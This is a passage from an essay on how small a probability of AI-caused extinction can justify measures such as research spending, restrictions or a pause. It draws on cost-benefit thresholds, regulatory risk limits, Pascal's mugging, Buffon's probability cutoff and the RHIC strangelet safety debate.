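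## How small a probability can justify action

After eight weeks of argument, the concerned group put the chance of catastrophe at one in five, and the skeptics put it at one in 800. This difference matters in practice only if some measure is worth taking at the higher estimate but not at the lower one. So it makes sense to work out what each measure costs and how likely catastrophe would have to be to justify it.

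### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability of extinction and *L* the loss if it happens. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, or *p* × *L*. A measure that removes a fraction *r* of the risk saves *p* × *r* × *L* on average. If the measure costs *C*, it is worth taking when the saving exceeds the cost, which means when

p > C / (r × L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. *C* and *L* must be in the same unit, so someone has to put a price on lives. *r* is the share of the risk that the measure removes, so an *r* of 10% lowers a 1% risk to 0.9%. *C* covers everything people give up, including any benefits the measure delays and any new dangers it creates.

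Proponents usually stress, correctly, that *L* is enormous, which makes the threshold tiny. But the threshold is a hundred times higher for a measure that costs a hundred times as much or works a hundredth as well.

If the chance of extinction is 0.01%, a measure that removes 10% of that risk would save 82,000 lives on average in a world of 8.2 billion people. The lists credit the 0.01% figure to LeCun, and the 10% is invented. The table shows the cost per life saved if the measure is a $10 billion research program, and if it is a restriction on AI that costs the economy $1 trillion.

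| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life, $10 billion program | Cost per life, $1 trillion restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 82,000 | $122,000 | $12.2 million |
| One in a million | 820 | $12.2 million | $1.22 billion |

American agencies have a yardstick for this, the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, then together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate such sums by asking people, or by looking at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has an annually updated table, which gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. (Not every agency still does this. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency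 stopped putting a money value on lives saved when it sets new clean-air rules for fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).)

By that standard, a probability of 0.01% easily justifies the research program and just about justifies the restriction. At one in a million, the research program is still just about justified, but the restriction clearly is not.

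But the table applies the American price to every life on Earth. If the US government pays the full cost and counts only its own citizens, about one in 24 of the world's people, each figure is 24 times higher. At 0.01%, the research program then costs about $2.9 million per American life and still passes easily, while the restriction costs about $290 million and fails badly. Someone who accepts the 0.01% figure can therefore consistently support the research and oppose the restriction.

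The value of a statistical life also has limits as a yardstick, because it is a price for small changes in risk. It suits a policy that reduces a tiny probability much better than one that would use up a large part of everyone's income. At $14.2 million each, 8.2 billion lives are worth $116 quadrillion, which is about a thousand times what the world produces in a year and more than anyone could pay.

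### What a pause would cost

The greatest harm from slowing AI would probably be the deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. Nick Bostrom, one of the worriers Alexander cited in 2015, has since given the most detailed account of this harm in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging.

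We can put this into the formula by measuring both *C* and *L* in lives. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose that a one-year pause removes 10% of the extinction risk, and that AI would otherwise have prevented 1% of that year's deaths. The pause then leads to 620,000 deaths that AI would have prevented, and it's justified if the chance of extinction is above 0.076%. If AI would have prevented nearly all the deaths, as Bostrom hopes, the threshold rises to 7.6%.

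The case against a pause is strongest for a skeptic who expects superhuman AI soon and thinks engineers will make it safe. It is weaker for skeptics who think the risk is low because powerful AI is a long way off, as LeCun used to argue. If they are right, the cures it could bring are also a long way off, and a pause now would delay very little.

People often make the mistake of judging a risk by its expected deaths without also estimating the benefits of taking it. A commenter did this in the forum thread *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing*. Someone had suggested that a 1-in-10,000 risk might be low enough to resume AI development, and the commenter replied that this meant 800,000 expected deaths. Another participant answered that AI might also save huge numbers of lives by reducing other threats to humanity.

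New dangers belong in *C* as well. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. Governments might build a permanent surveillance apparatus to enforce the pause. Even a small chance of backfiring can cancel the benefit. If a pause removes a tenth of a 0.1% risk of extinction but creates a new 1-in-10,000 risk, the total risk stays the same.

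How much risk would it be reasonable to accept for the sake of AI's benefits? Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put this to an imaginary planner who wants the best for humanity. The planner can refuse powerful AI and have the economy grow at 1.75% a year forever, or accept it and get either much faster growth or immediate extinction. If *W₀* is the value of the slow future and *W_A* the value of the fast one, the highest extinction risk the planner should accept is

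1 − W₀ / W_A

With growth of 30% a year and future benefits discounted at 3% a year, the extinction risk the planner accepts depends almost entirely on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering, which Growiec and Prettner measure with a number, θ. The planner accepts a 45% risk when θ is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 when it is 2. (The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most studies of how people handle risk in their own lives, but they admit that nobody knows whether those studies apply to the survival of the species.

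An economist could therefore defend almost any limit on acceptable risk between one in two and one in 87,000 without disagreeing with anyone about AI. Someone who thinks a society a thousand times richer would be only slightly better than ours should accept only a small risk to get there. But the model counts only income, and someone who wants a cure for their child's cancer may reasonably accept more risk.

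### Two attempts at a budget

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that companies build it anyway. He starts with Covid, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the average American produces in a year.

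In his main scenario, Jones assumes a one-time 1% chance, about ten years from now, that AI kills everyone. He assumes that spending can reduce only half of that risk, that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that portion, and that future generations have no weight. He concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on the problem every year for ten years. Giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises that figure to 29.5%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

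These percentages look too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. In his main scenario, that spending cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%, but eliminating the entire risk would be worth only $100,000. The error seems to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version, where Jones measures the value of a life in years of income but includes only one year's cost of a ten-year program in his equation. With all ten years included, the best amount to spend in the main scenario is zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%, or if spending reduces the risk much more than he assumes.

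Jones's simpler argument still holds. A program costing 1% of GDP for ten years comes to $8,500 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the program is worth its cost if it lowers each person's chance of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1% risk. The calculation doesn't show whether any program could do that. Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk is a guess, and he also tries values from almost no effect to almost complete success.

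In January 2026 Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that we should act because the risk is "there and not zero". His own model doesn't support that, because a nonzero risk justifies spending only if some measure reduces it at a reasonable price. Even with the generous accounting, the model's optimal spending is zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if safety spending is a fifth as effective as in the main scenario.

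In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley and the researcher Carl Shulman avoid the problem of units by evaluating a specific list of things to fund. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a risk of about 1.85% per decade. That gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

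They then propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, and AI safety research. They assume this would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The sum goes like this:

1. If at least five billion of nine billion people would die, a reduction of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
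2. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are alive today, so the package pays for itself even if future people don't matter. Shulman and Thornley deliberately avoid relying on future people to make their case. Longtermists, who think safeguarding the far future is among the most important things we can do, often appeal to the trillions of people who might one day live. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't act on that argument, because it would justify huge sacrifices by present voters for minuscule reductions in risk.

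The weak point is again *r*, because they have no data for the 0.1 points. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate, which would make the benefits over five times the cost. But if the reduction in risk is below about 0.06 points, the package costs more than it's worth by their cautious calculation. If the measures do nothing, the government will have wasted $400 billion.

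The package also isn't mainly about AI, which accounts for at most $10 billion of it, so a skeptic about AI could accept nearly all of the proposals. Much of the rest is for preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley argue that those measures would be worthwhile even if they only prevented another Covid.

Their method can test the AI part separately, though. Under the same cautious rules, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the ten-year risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. If the research removes a tenth of the risk, the spending is justified when the risk is at least about one in 6,500 over the decade. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly, is about one in 2,000 per decade, which is high enough. The 0.01% on the lists is too low even if all of it falls within the next ten years. It would be high enough if the government counted foreigners' lives or used the current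 value of a life.

### The limits other industries work to

Regulators of dangerous industries often set a level that a risk shouldn't exceed, instead of asking how much to pay to reduce it.

| Hazard | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| A type of failure that would destroy an airliner (US and Europe) | About one in a billion per flight hour |
| Serious damage to a reactor core (US) | One in 10,000 per reactor per year |
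| A member of the public dying from an industrial hazard (Britain) | Intolerable above one in 10,000 per year; broadly acceptable below one in a million |

Between the two British levels, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, which is a cost-benefit test weighted toward safety.

Since extinction would kill everybody, its yearly probability is also each person's yearly chance of dying from it. A 10% risk spread over a century is about one in 1,000 a year, ten times the level Britain considers intolerable for the public. The 0.01% on the lists, over the same period, is one in a million a year, the threshold for "broadly acceptable" risk. So a skeptic who believes that figure can point to an existing safety standard that AI meets.

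However, regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. British guidance treats an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year. If the limit shrinks in proportion to the number of deaths, then the limit for killing all 8.2 billion people is one in 820 billion a year. Even Ng's figure, which works out at one in a billion a year, is hundreds of times too high, and the natural risk from giant asteroids also exceeds the limit. A limit below the natural risk isn't much use for judging AI companies, so the limit for extinction can't be set simply by scaling down the limits for chemical plants.

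In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell takes one in ten million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Extinction is much worse, so he puts its acceptable chance at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

Russell's starting point is a thousand times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage and closer to what designers calculate for some of the newest reactors. At least five power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000, which is worse than either figure. Russell's multiples also imply that the present risk is 0.1%, although the same article quotes AI executives' estimates of 10% to 25%. He may have spread a 10% risk over a century to get a yearly figure. These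 discrepancies do little to help the companies, because 0.1% a year is still far above any of these limits.

In May 2025 Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate, before building a superintelligence, the probability that it would escape human control. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Compton later said that they would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Tegmark's own estimate of the Compton constant was about 90%.

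Tegmark's critics could challenge this precedent. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, insisted that atmospheric ignition had never been a matter of probability because the physics ruled it out. Those scientists had a theory of nuclear reactions that could give them a definite answer. AI companies have no comparable theory, so a Compton constant calculated today would be an opinion.

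Russell and Tegmark would probably reply that this is the point, and that the burden of proof should be on the builder, as Tegmark said in the Munk Debate. In October 2025 Russell signed a public call to ban the development of superintelligence, and according to NDTV he has asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". But because nobody can yet show that a system meets a strict limit, any such limit would work as a ban, whether the true risk is one in five or one in a billion. So a government that adopts the limit still has to decide whether a ban would do more good than harm, and for that it needs at least a rough probability of catastrophe.

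### Would you board this plane?

In March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin published an essay in the New York Times that asked readers whether they would board an airplane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone on board. The comparison has been popular ever since, and the Boeing version from September 2026 is a variation on it. Axios added that almost nobody would accept such a risk from a drug or a nuclear reactor either.

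The intuition is sound within its limits, and it also applies to probabilities well below 10%. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day. If each had a 0.01% chance of crashing, about ten would crash every day and hardly anybody would fly. So if the argument works, it also works against the figure on the lists.

The plane comparison makes the passenger's choice too easy, though. You can refuse to board because staying home is safe and another plane will leave in an hour. People accept much worse odds when they want something they can't get otherwise. NASA lost two of its 135 space shuttle flights, and astronauts kept volunteering. Bostrom makes this objection to a similar comparison, Russian roulette, which Russell was still using in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A roulette player gains nothing worth dying for. Bostrom thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who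 is considering a dangerous operation, because everyone alive will die anyway without some medical revolution.

He supports this with a simple calculation. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it still raises average life expectancy when

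(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%.

That conclusion follows from counting only average years of life, and it's hardly a policy. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die on the spot. When he allows for this reluctance and for progress in safety research, the best choice in his models is often to develop AI quickly, then pause for months or a few years to test it before full use. Launching at once is best mostly when the initial risk is low. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom still finds the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

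The surgery comparison also has faults. A surgeon has a record of past operations, while the chance that superintelligence cures aging is as speculative as the chance that it kills us. A patient can also refuse surgery, but nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept the risk of superintelligence, and a healthy twenty-year-old has much less reason to accept it than a ninety-year-old. Bostrom also deliberately leaves future generations out of this calculation. If their existence matters, extinction is a far greater loss than 40 years of life per person, and the acceptable risk drops sharply.

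AI researchers also resemble the plane's engineers less than the comparison suggests. If half the engineers gave the same warning, a passenger would assume they had seen a fault such as a cracked wing. The "half" in the 2023 essay came from a survey that only about one in six of the researchers contacted had answered, and their figures were guesses about machines that didn't exist. Still, a passenger who heard such guesses would want an inspection before takeoff, even if the guesses were probably wrong. The comparison works well as an argument for inspections, which are cheap and take little of the passengers' time, but much less well as an argument for never flying.

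### Setting the thresholds first

Aryeh Englander, the graduate student whom Marcus quoted on p(doom), recommends starting with the decisions. He suggests first roughly estimating the cutoffs, the probabilities at which you would start or stop supporting each measure, and then a plausible range for the risk. If the whole range lies on one side of a cutoff, you can stop, because a better estimate wouldn't change what you do. If the range includes a cutoff, it may be worth paying for more research, for instance by breaking the question into parts and giving each part to people who know about it.

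People who name their thresholds in advance can't easily adjust them later to suit a conclusion they already like, an advantage Englander doesn't stress.

The table below applies his advice to the measures above, counting everyone in the world and using the current American value for each life. Each measure is assumed to remove 10% of the risk.

| Measure | Threshold | Ng, 1 in 10 million | The lists' figure for LeCun, 0.01% | Superforecasters, 0.38% | Concerned group, 20% |
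|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion research program | 1 in 1.2 million | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion restriction | 1 in 11,600 | No | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| One-year pause, if AI would prevent 1% of deaths | 0.076% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One-year pause, if AI would prevent nearly all deaths | 7.6% | No | No | No | Yes |

The estimates don't all cover the same outcome or period, so the answers are rough. The superforecasters and the concerned group disagree about the risk by a factor of about 50, but this changes the answer only in the last row. For the first three measures, they could debate whether the measures would work instead of debating p(doom).

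That argument would be worth having, because the thresholds depend heavily on the assumed 10% reduction in risk. If each measure removed only 0.1% of the risk, every threshold would be a hundred times higher. The research program would be justified only if the risk were at least about one in 11,600, and the $1 trillion restriction only if it were at least 0.86%, which is higher than the superforecasters' estimate. A measure that removes none of the risk isn't justified at any probability.

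Ng's estimate of one in ten million is too low to justify any measure in the table, but it would still justify spending a little over $1 billion on a measure that removes a tenth of the risk. That would pay for a lot of the scenario-writing and estimating that he asked Congress to fund in 2023.

Gowers's example of eight million lives saved requires *p* × *r* to be 0.001, a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. If he had meant a thousandth of the existing risk, the number of lives saved would be 82,000 at a risk of 1% and 820 at 0.01%. The Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute that Gowers advises, admits that a treaty to slow AI would probably do much more for safety than better theory, at least in the short term, but he thinks as many people as possible should work on the problem.

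Suppose the institute spent $1 billion. At $14.2 million a life, it would be worth the money if it saved about 70 lives on average, so it would only have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 116 million. That's less than a hundred-thousandth of the reduction Gowers imagined. It's hard to rule out that a group of capable mathematicians could manage that, but it's just as hard to rule it out for almost any other group with a plan to save the world. The arithmetic then starts to resemble Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to justify anything.

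## Arguments for ignoring very small probabilities

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and has to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger promises to come back tomorrow with ten times the money in it. Pascal thinks there's a one in 1,000 chance of that, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money. Pascal sensibly replies that he finds the bigger promise much harder to believe, because he doubts the mugger has that much.

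The mugger then announces that he has magical powers. How likely is it, he asks, that he really has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous? Pascal puts it at one in 10 quadrillion. This is arguably where he goes wrong, because he has agreed to a probability before hearing the promise, and the mugger can now choose the promise to suit. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal's expected gain is

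(1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days

and he hands over the wallet. Nothing in the deal is infinite, so he can't blame the paradoxes of infinity, as he could with his own famous wager about heaven. He loses his money because he multiplies probabilities by stakes and puts no limit on how much happiness can be worth.

Multiplying a small chance of extinction by the number of lives at stake is the same kind of calculation as in Pascal's mugging, and the stakes can grow here too. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) roughly estimated that destroying the Earth would prevent 100 quadrillion future lives, if ten billion people at a time could otherwise live here for another billion years. By this reasoning, a stranger with a one in 10 quadrillion chance of saving the world would save ten lives on average, so you ought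 to give him your wallet. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a quiet pub, where the stranger wants a pint and appeals to existential risk instead of magic. Proponents have known about the problem since at least 2007, when Eliezer Yudkowsky named it.

### Which probabilities are small enough?

Many proponents think the Pascal's mugging objection doesn't apply to them, because a 0.01% chance of catastrophe is a trillion times larger than the chance Pascal gave the mugger of keeping his promise. People insure their houses against dangers about as unlikely as 0.01%, and nobody considers that a case of Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which we should take it seriously. It dismisses the objection for AI because "claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny".

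Proponents can fairly answer people who call any worry about AI extinction a Pascal's mugging by pointing out that others claim higher probabilities. But this doesn't refute Andrew Ng, who claims a probability below one in ten million for the route he considered.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have pointed to seatbelts as a precedent for acting on probabilities as small as Ng's, since a seatbelt has perhaps a one in a million chance of saving your life on any given trip. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but objects that people wear them to reduce a lifetime risk of about one in 100. It doesn't follow that you should make a large sacrifice for a single one in a million chance of something enormous.

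Regulators hold airliners to about one catastrophic failure of each type per billion flight hours. With 100,000 flights a day, averaging say two hours each, a type of failure at that limit would destroy an airliner about once every 14 years. The tiny probability matters because airlines take the risk so often. Humanity can only go extinct once, so a proponent of acting on a one in a billion chance of extinction can't justify it the same way.

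The probability to compare with the one in Pascal's mugging is also the chance that a measure makes the difference, rather than the risk itself. If the risk is 10% and a treaty removes a tenth of it, the treaty has a 1% chance of saving everyone, which is far too high to count as a Pascal's mugging. If the risk is 0.01%, the same treaty has a one in 100,000 chance. A $1 billion institute that lowers the risk by one in 116 million, just enough to justify its cost, is somewhat like Pascal's mugging even if the risk is 20%. Its supporters can answer that it is one project among many, like one car trip among thousands, and that together the projects might lower the risk by a percentage point. That is a good answer if they have some reason to expect such a reduction.

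### Buffon's one in 10,000

One way to escape the mugger is to treat every probability below some cutoff as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714 as a solution to the St. Petersburg paradox, which concerns a game where you toss a coin until it lands heads. The prize starts at one écu, a French coin, and doubles with each tails. Every possible length of game adds half an écu to the average prize, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon had a child play the game 2,048 times, and the average prize in those games was just under five écus.

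Buffon also put a number on the cutoff, in a 1777 essay that Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated as *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*. People fear nothing more than death, he reasoned, yet a 56-year-old man who feels well doesn't worry about dying today. By Buffon's mortality tables, the odds were 10,189 to 1 that such a man would live through the next 24 hours. Buffon concluded that if we ignore a chance of about one in 10,000 even when it's a chance of death, we should treat any chance that small as zero. He applied this to hopes as well, arguing that you could bet at even odds that a man who buys one ticket a day in a lottery with 10,000 blanks and a single prize will die before he wins.

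The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, liked the method but disagreed with the number. The mortality tables include people who are already ill and do fear death, so he thought one in 100,000 was closer to the chance of death that healthy people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet used another method and got a very different answer. The fraction is arbitrary, a criticism made in the old treatise *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*.

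The historian Edward Gibbon made a better objection in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*. He agreed that people disregard the chance of dying today, but said this was the result of "thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He asked whether we would feel perfectly easy if a public lottery were about to choose somebody to die on the spot and our name were on one of the 10,000 tickets.

Buffon's cutoff is 0.01%, the same figure that lists of p(doom) estimates attribute to Yann LeCun without a traceable source. A skeptic who accepts both the cutoff and the estimate can say that the risk counts for nothing. But whether reducing the risk is worthwhile then depends on which cutoff the skeptic chooses, and on whether it applies to the risk itself or to the reduction. By ordinary arithmetic, a $10 billion research program that cuts a 0.01% risk by a tenth is well worth its cost. Under Buffon's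 rule it is worthless. Under Daniel Bernoulli's lower cutoff, the program is worthwhile if the cutoff applies to the 0.01% risk, but worthless if it applies to the one in 100,000 by which the program lowers that risk.

Another problem is that whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on how it is divided. If the 56-year-old's daily risk of dying never changed, he would have a 51% chance of dying within twenty years. Nobody would call that zero, but it is made up of about 7,300 daily risks that Buffon does call zero. The 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 that the concerned group gave in 2023 comes to roughly one in 130,000 a day, so a government that decided each day whether to act on AI could ignore the risk every time.

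Risks can be split by cause too. Twenty different routes to extinction with a probability of 0.009% each would add up to 0.18%, but anyone who lists them separately can ignore them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that cutoffs therefore make our choices depend on how we describe the world. Barrington adds that people who exclude an outcome stop caring how bad it is. Under Buffon's rule, you should prefer a machine with a one in 11,000 chance of killing everyone to a machine with a one in 9,000 chance of killing one person.

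The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that always maximizing expected value can needlessly leave people, with high probability, poor and "on death's door". He would discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the stakes, so the mugger can't get around the rule by raising them. Monton's rule needn't conflict with Cromwell's, since you can believe something has a tiny probability, let evidence raise it, and leave it out of your decisions until it passes the cutoff.

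Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes between rounding down known chances, such as lottery odds, and rounding down credences, which reflect our uncertainty about how the world is. The second kind is relevant to AI because every published probability of extinction is a credence. It makes some sense to ignore a number that somebody has more or less made up. But it's also harder to apply a cutoff to such a number, since hardly anyone can tell whether their credence is one in 9,000 or one in 11,000.

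In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith replaces the numerical cutoff with what he calls normic risk. Roughly, a risk is low in this sense if the harm would require something abnormal enough to need a special explanation. This avoids the arbitrary fraction, but it won't help skeptics and proponents agree, because Pinker thinks it would take extraordinary foolishness for people to build an AI that kills everyone, while Yudkowsky thinks that is what happens by default.

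### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every general rule, however sophisticated, has a serious drawback.

In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but only works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower again. After *n* trades you hold a ticket for

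10ⁿ years, with probability 0.999ⁿ

Each trade seems worth making because it multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds. But after 50,000 trades, your ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

You can respond in three ways. If you accept every trade, you are what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless: you would give up any sure thing for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough prize, so the mugger could persuade you to pay. If you refuse some trade however large the prize, you are timid. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

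Buffon's rule is timid. The probability falls below one in 10,000 at the 9,206th trade, so you would make 9,205 trades and then refuse the next whatever it offered, although it lowers the odds by the same 0.1% as all the others. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, tail discounting, which groups the best outcomes together and the worst outcomes together before applying the cutoff, and uses these extremes only to break ties. Dividing the risk of extinction into twenty routes therefore doesn't let you ignore it. But the rule is still timid, and the cutoff is still arbitrary.

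To see what's wrong with timidity, suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on and saving 1,000 people. A new version saves 10,000 people when it switches on, except that 1% of those times it malfunctions and saves 999. That's clearly an improvement. Each further improvement multiplies the usual number saved by ten and subtracts one from the number saved in a malfunction. After 1,000 improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and saves nobody if it malfunctions. A timid rule can require you to prefer the original machine, because the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%.

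If value has an upper limit, as some defenders of timidity think, then the importance of helping people on Earth can depend on how many happy lives there have been in distant galaxies, which seems absurd. Recklessness is just as hard to accept, because it ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any guaranteed finite reward, which brings back Pascal's original wager.

A skeptic can't dismiss expected-value arguments by pointing to Pascal's mugging alone, because the alternatives have absurd consequences too. But a proponent can't treat multiplying probabilities by stakes as plain common sense either. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments count especially heavily against timidity about bad outcomes, the kind that matters for extinction. Most disputes about AI don't depend on how to treat very small probabilities, though. People who put the risk at one in 800 and at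 one in five can argue about a pause without settling that question.

### The collider that might have eaten the Earth

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to open RHIC, a collider that would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek explained in Scientific American why it wouldn't produce black holes, then mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it could produce strangelets, specks of a new stable form of matter. In the worst case, a negatively charged strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it had consumed the planet. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but reporters were interested, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

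Physicists had a good way to check the risk, because similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays smash heavy nuclei into the Moon, for example, and have not destroyed it. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any dangerous strangelets these collisions produced would drift into newly forming stars and blow them up, so the number of exploding stars limits how often such strangelets can be produced. They calculated that RHIC had at most a one in 500 million chance per year of making one, and concluded that it was safe to run for 500 million years.

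Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow. If the risk were at that limit, the Earth would have a 63% chance of being destroyed within 500 million years. The Brookhaven committee made a worse mistake in the first version of its report, which said that an upper bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Buffon, who treated probabilities below one in 10,000 as zero, might have agreed. The committee removed the phrase after Kent complained.

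Kent's main objection was about expected loss. Dar and colleagues had put the upper limit on the risk at one in 50 million over the ten years RHIC was supposed to run. With six billion people then alive, that comes to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and Kent argued that a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the estimate, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the two numbers.

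British guidance on radioactive waste called for reducing the risk of accidents that might kill a handful of people to about one in a million per year. Kent scaled this limit up to the whole population and got one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) per year. Counting future generations made the limit ten million times stricter.

Kent considered several replies. One is that he counted the risk but not the benefits of the physics, which could one day save lives. He accepted that benefits might justify a higher limit, but said the physicists would then have to argue that the risk was worth taking, whereas they had called it negligible. Another is that a new risk is fine if it's smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent answered that everyone eventually dies of natural causes, but that this wouldn't excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

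Kent himself gives the best reply to his argument when he notes that 120 is an upper limit and the true number may well be zero. Observing the stars can't settle which, because they would look the same either way. The revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, declined to decide what probability would be acceptable and relied mainly on theory instead. A catastrophe would require that strange matter be stable, that small lumps of it survive and be negatively charged, and that the collider make one. Physicists had reasons to doubt each of these conditions, and RHIC opened in 2000.

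Ng's one in ten million is also an upper limit, but it rests on three guesses, whereas the physicists based theirs on a tested theory and the Moon's survival under cosmic rays.

### When the safety argument might be wrong

Suppose an expert works out that a disaster has a one in a million chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is

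risk = P(harm, given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(harm, given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

If an expert puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but the argument behind that estimate has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1% chance of happening if it is, the possible flaw adds a one in 10,000 chance of disaster. That is 100 times the expert's estimate, so lowering the estimate would barely change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below one in 10⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would cause a disaster. Nobody is reliable enough to justify a figure that small. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent notes that scientists normally dismiss a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right,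 but that even a one in a million chance of error is too high when an argument is supposed to rule out the end of the world.

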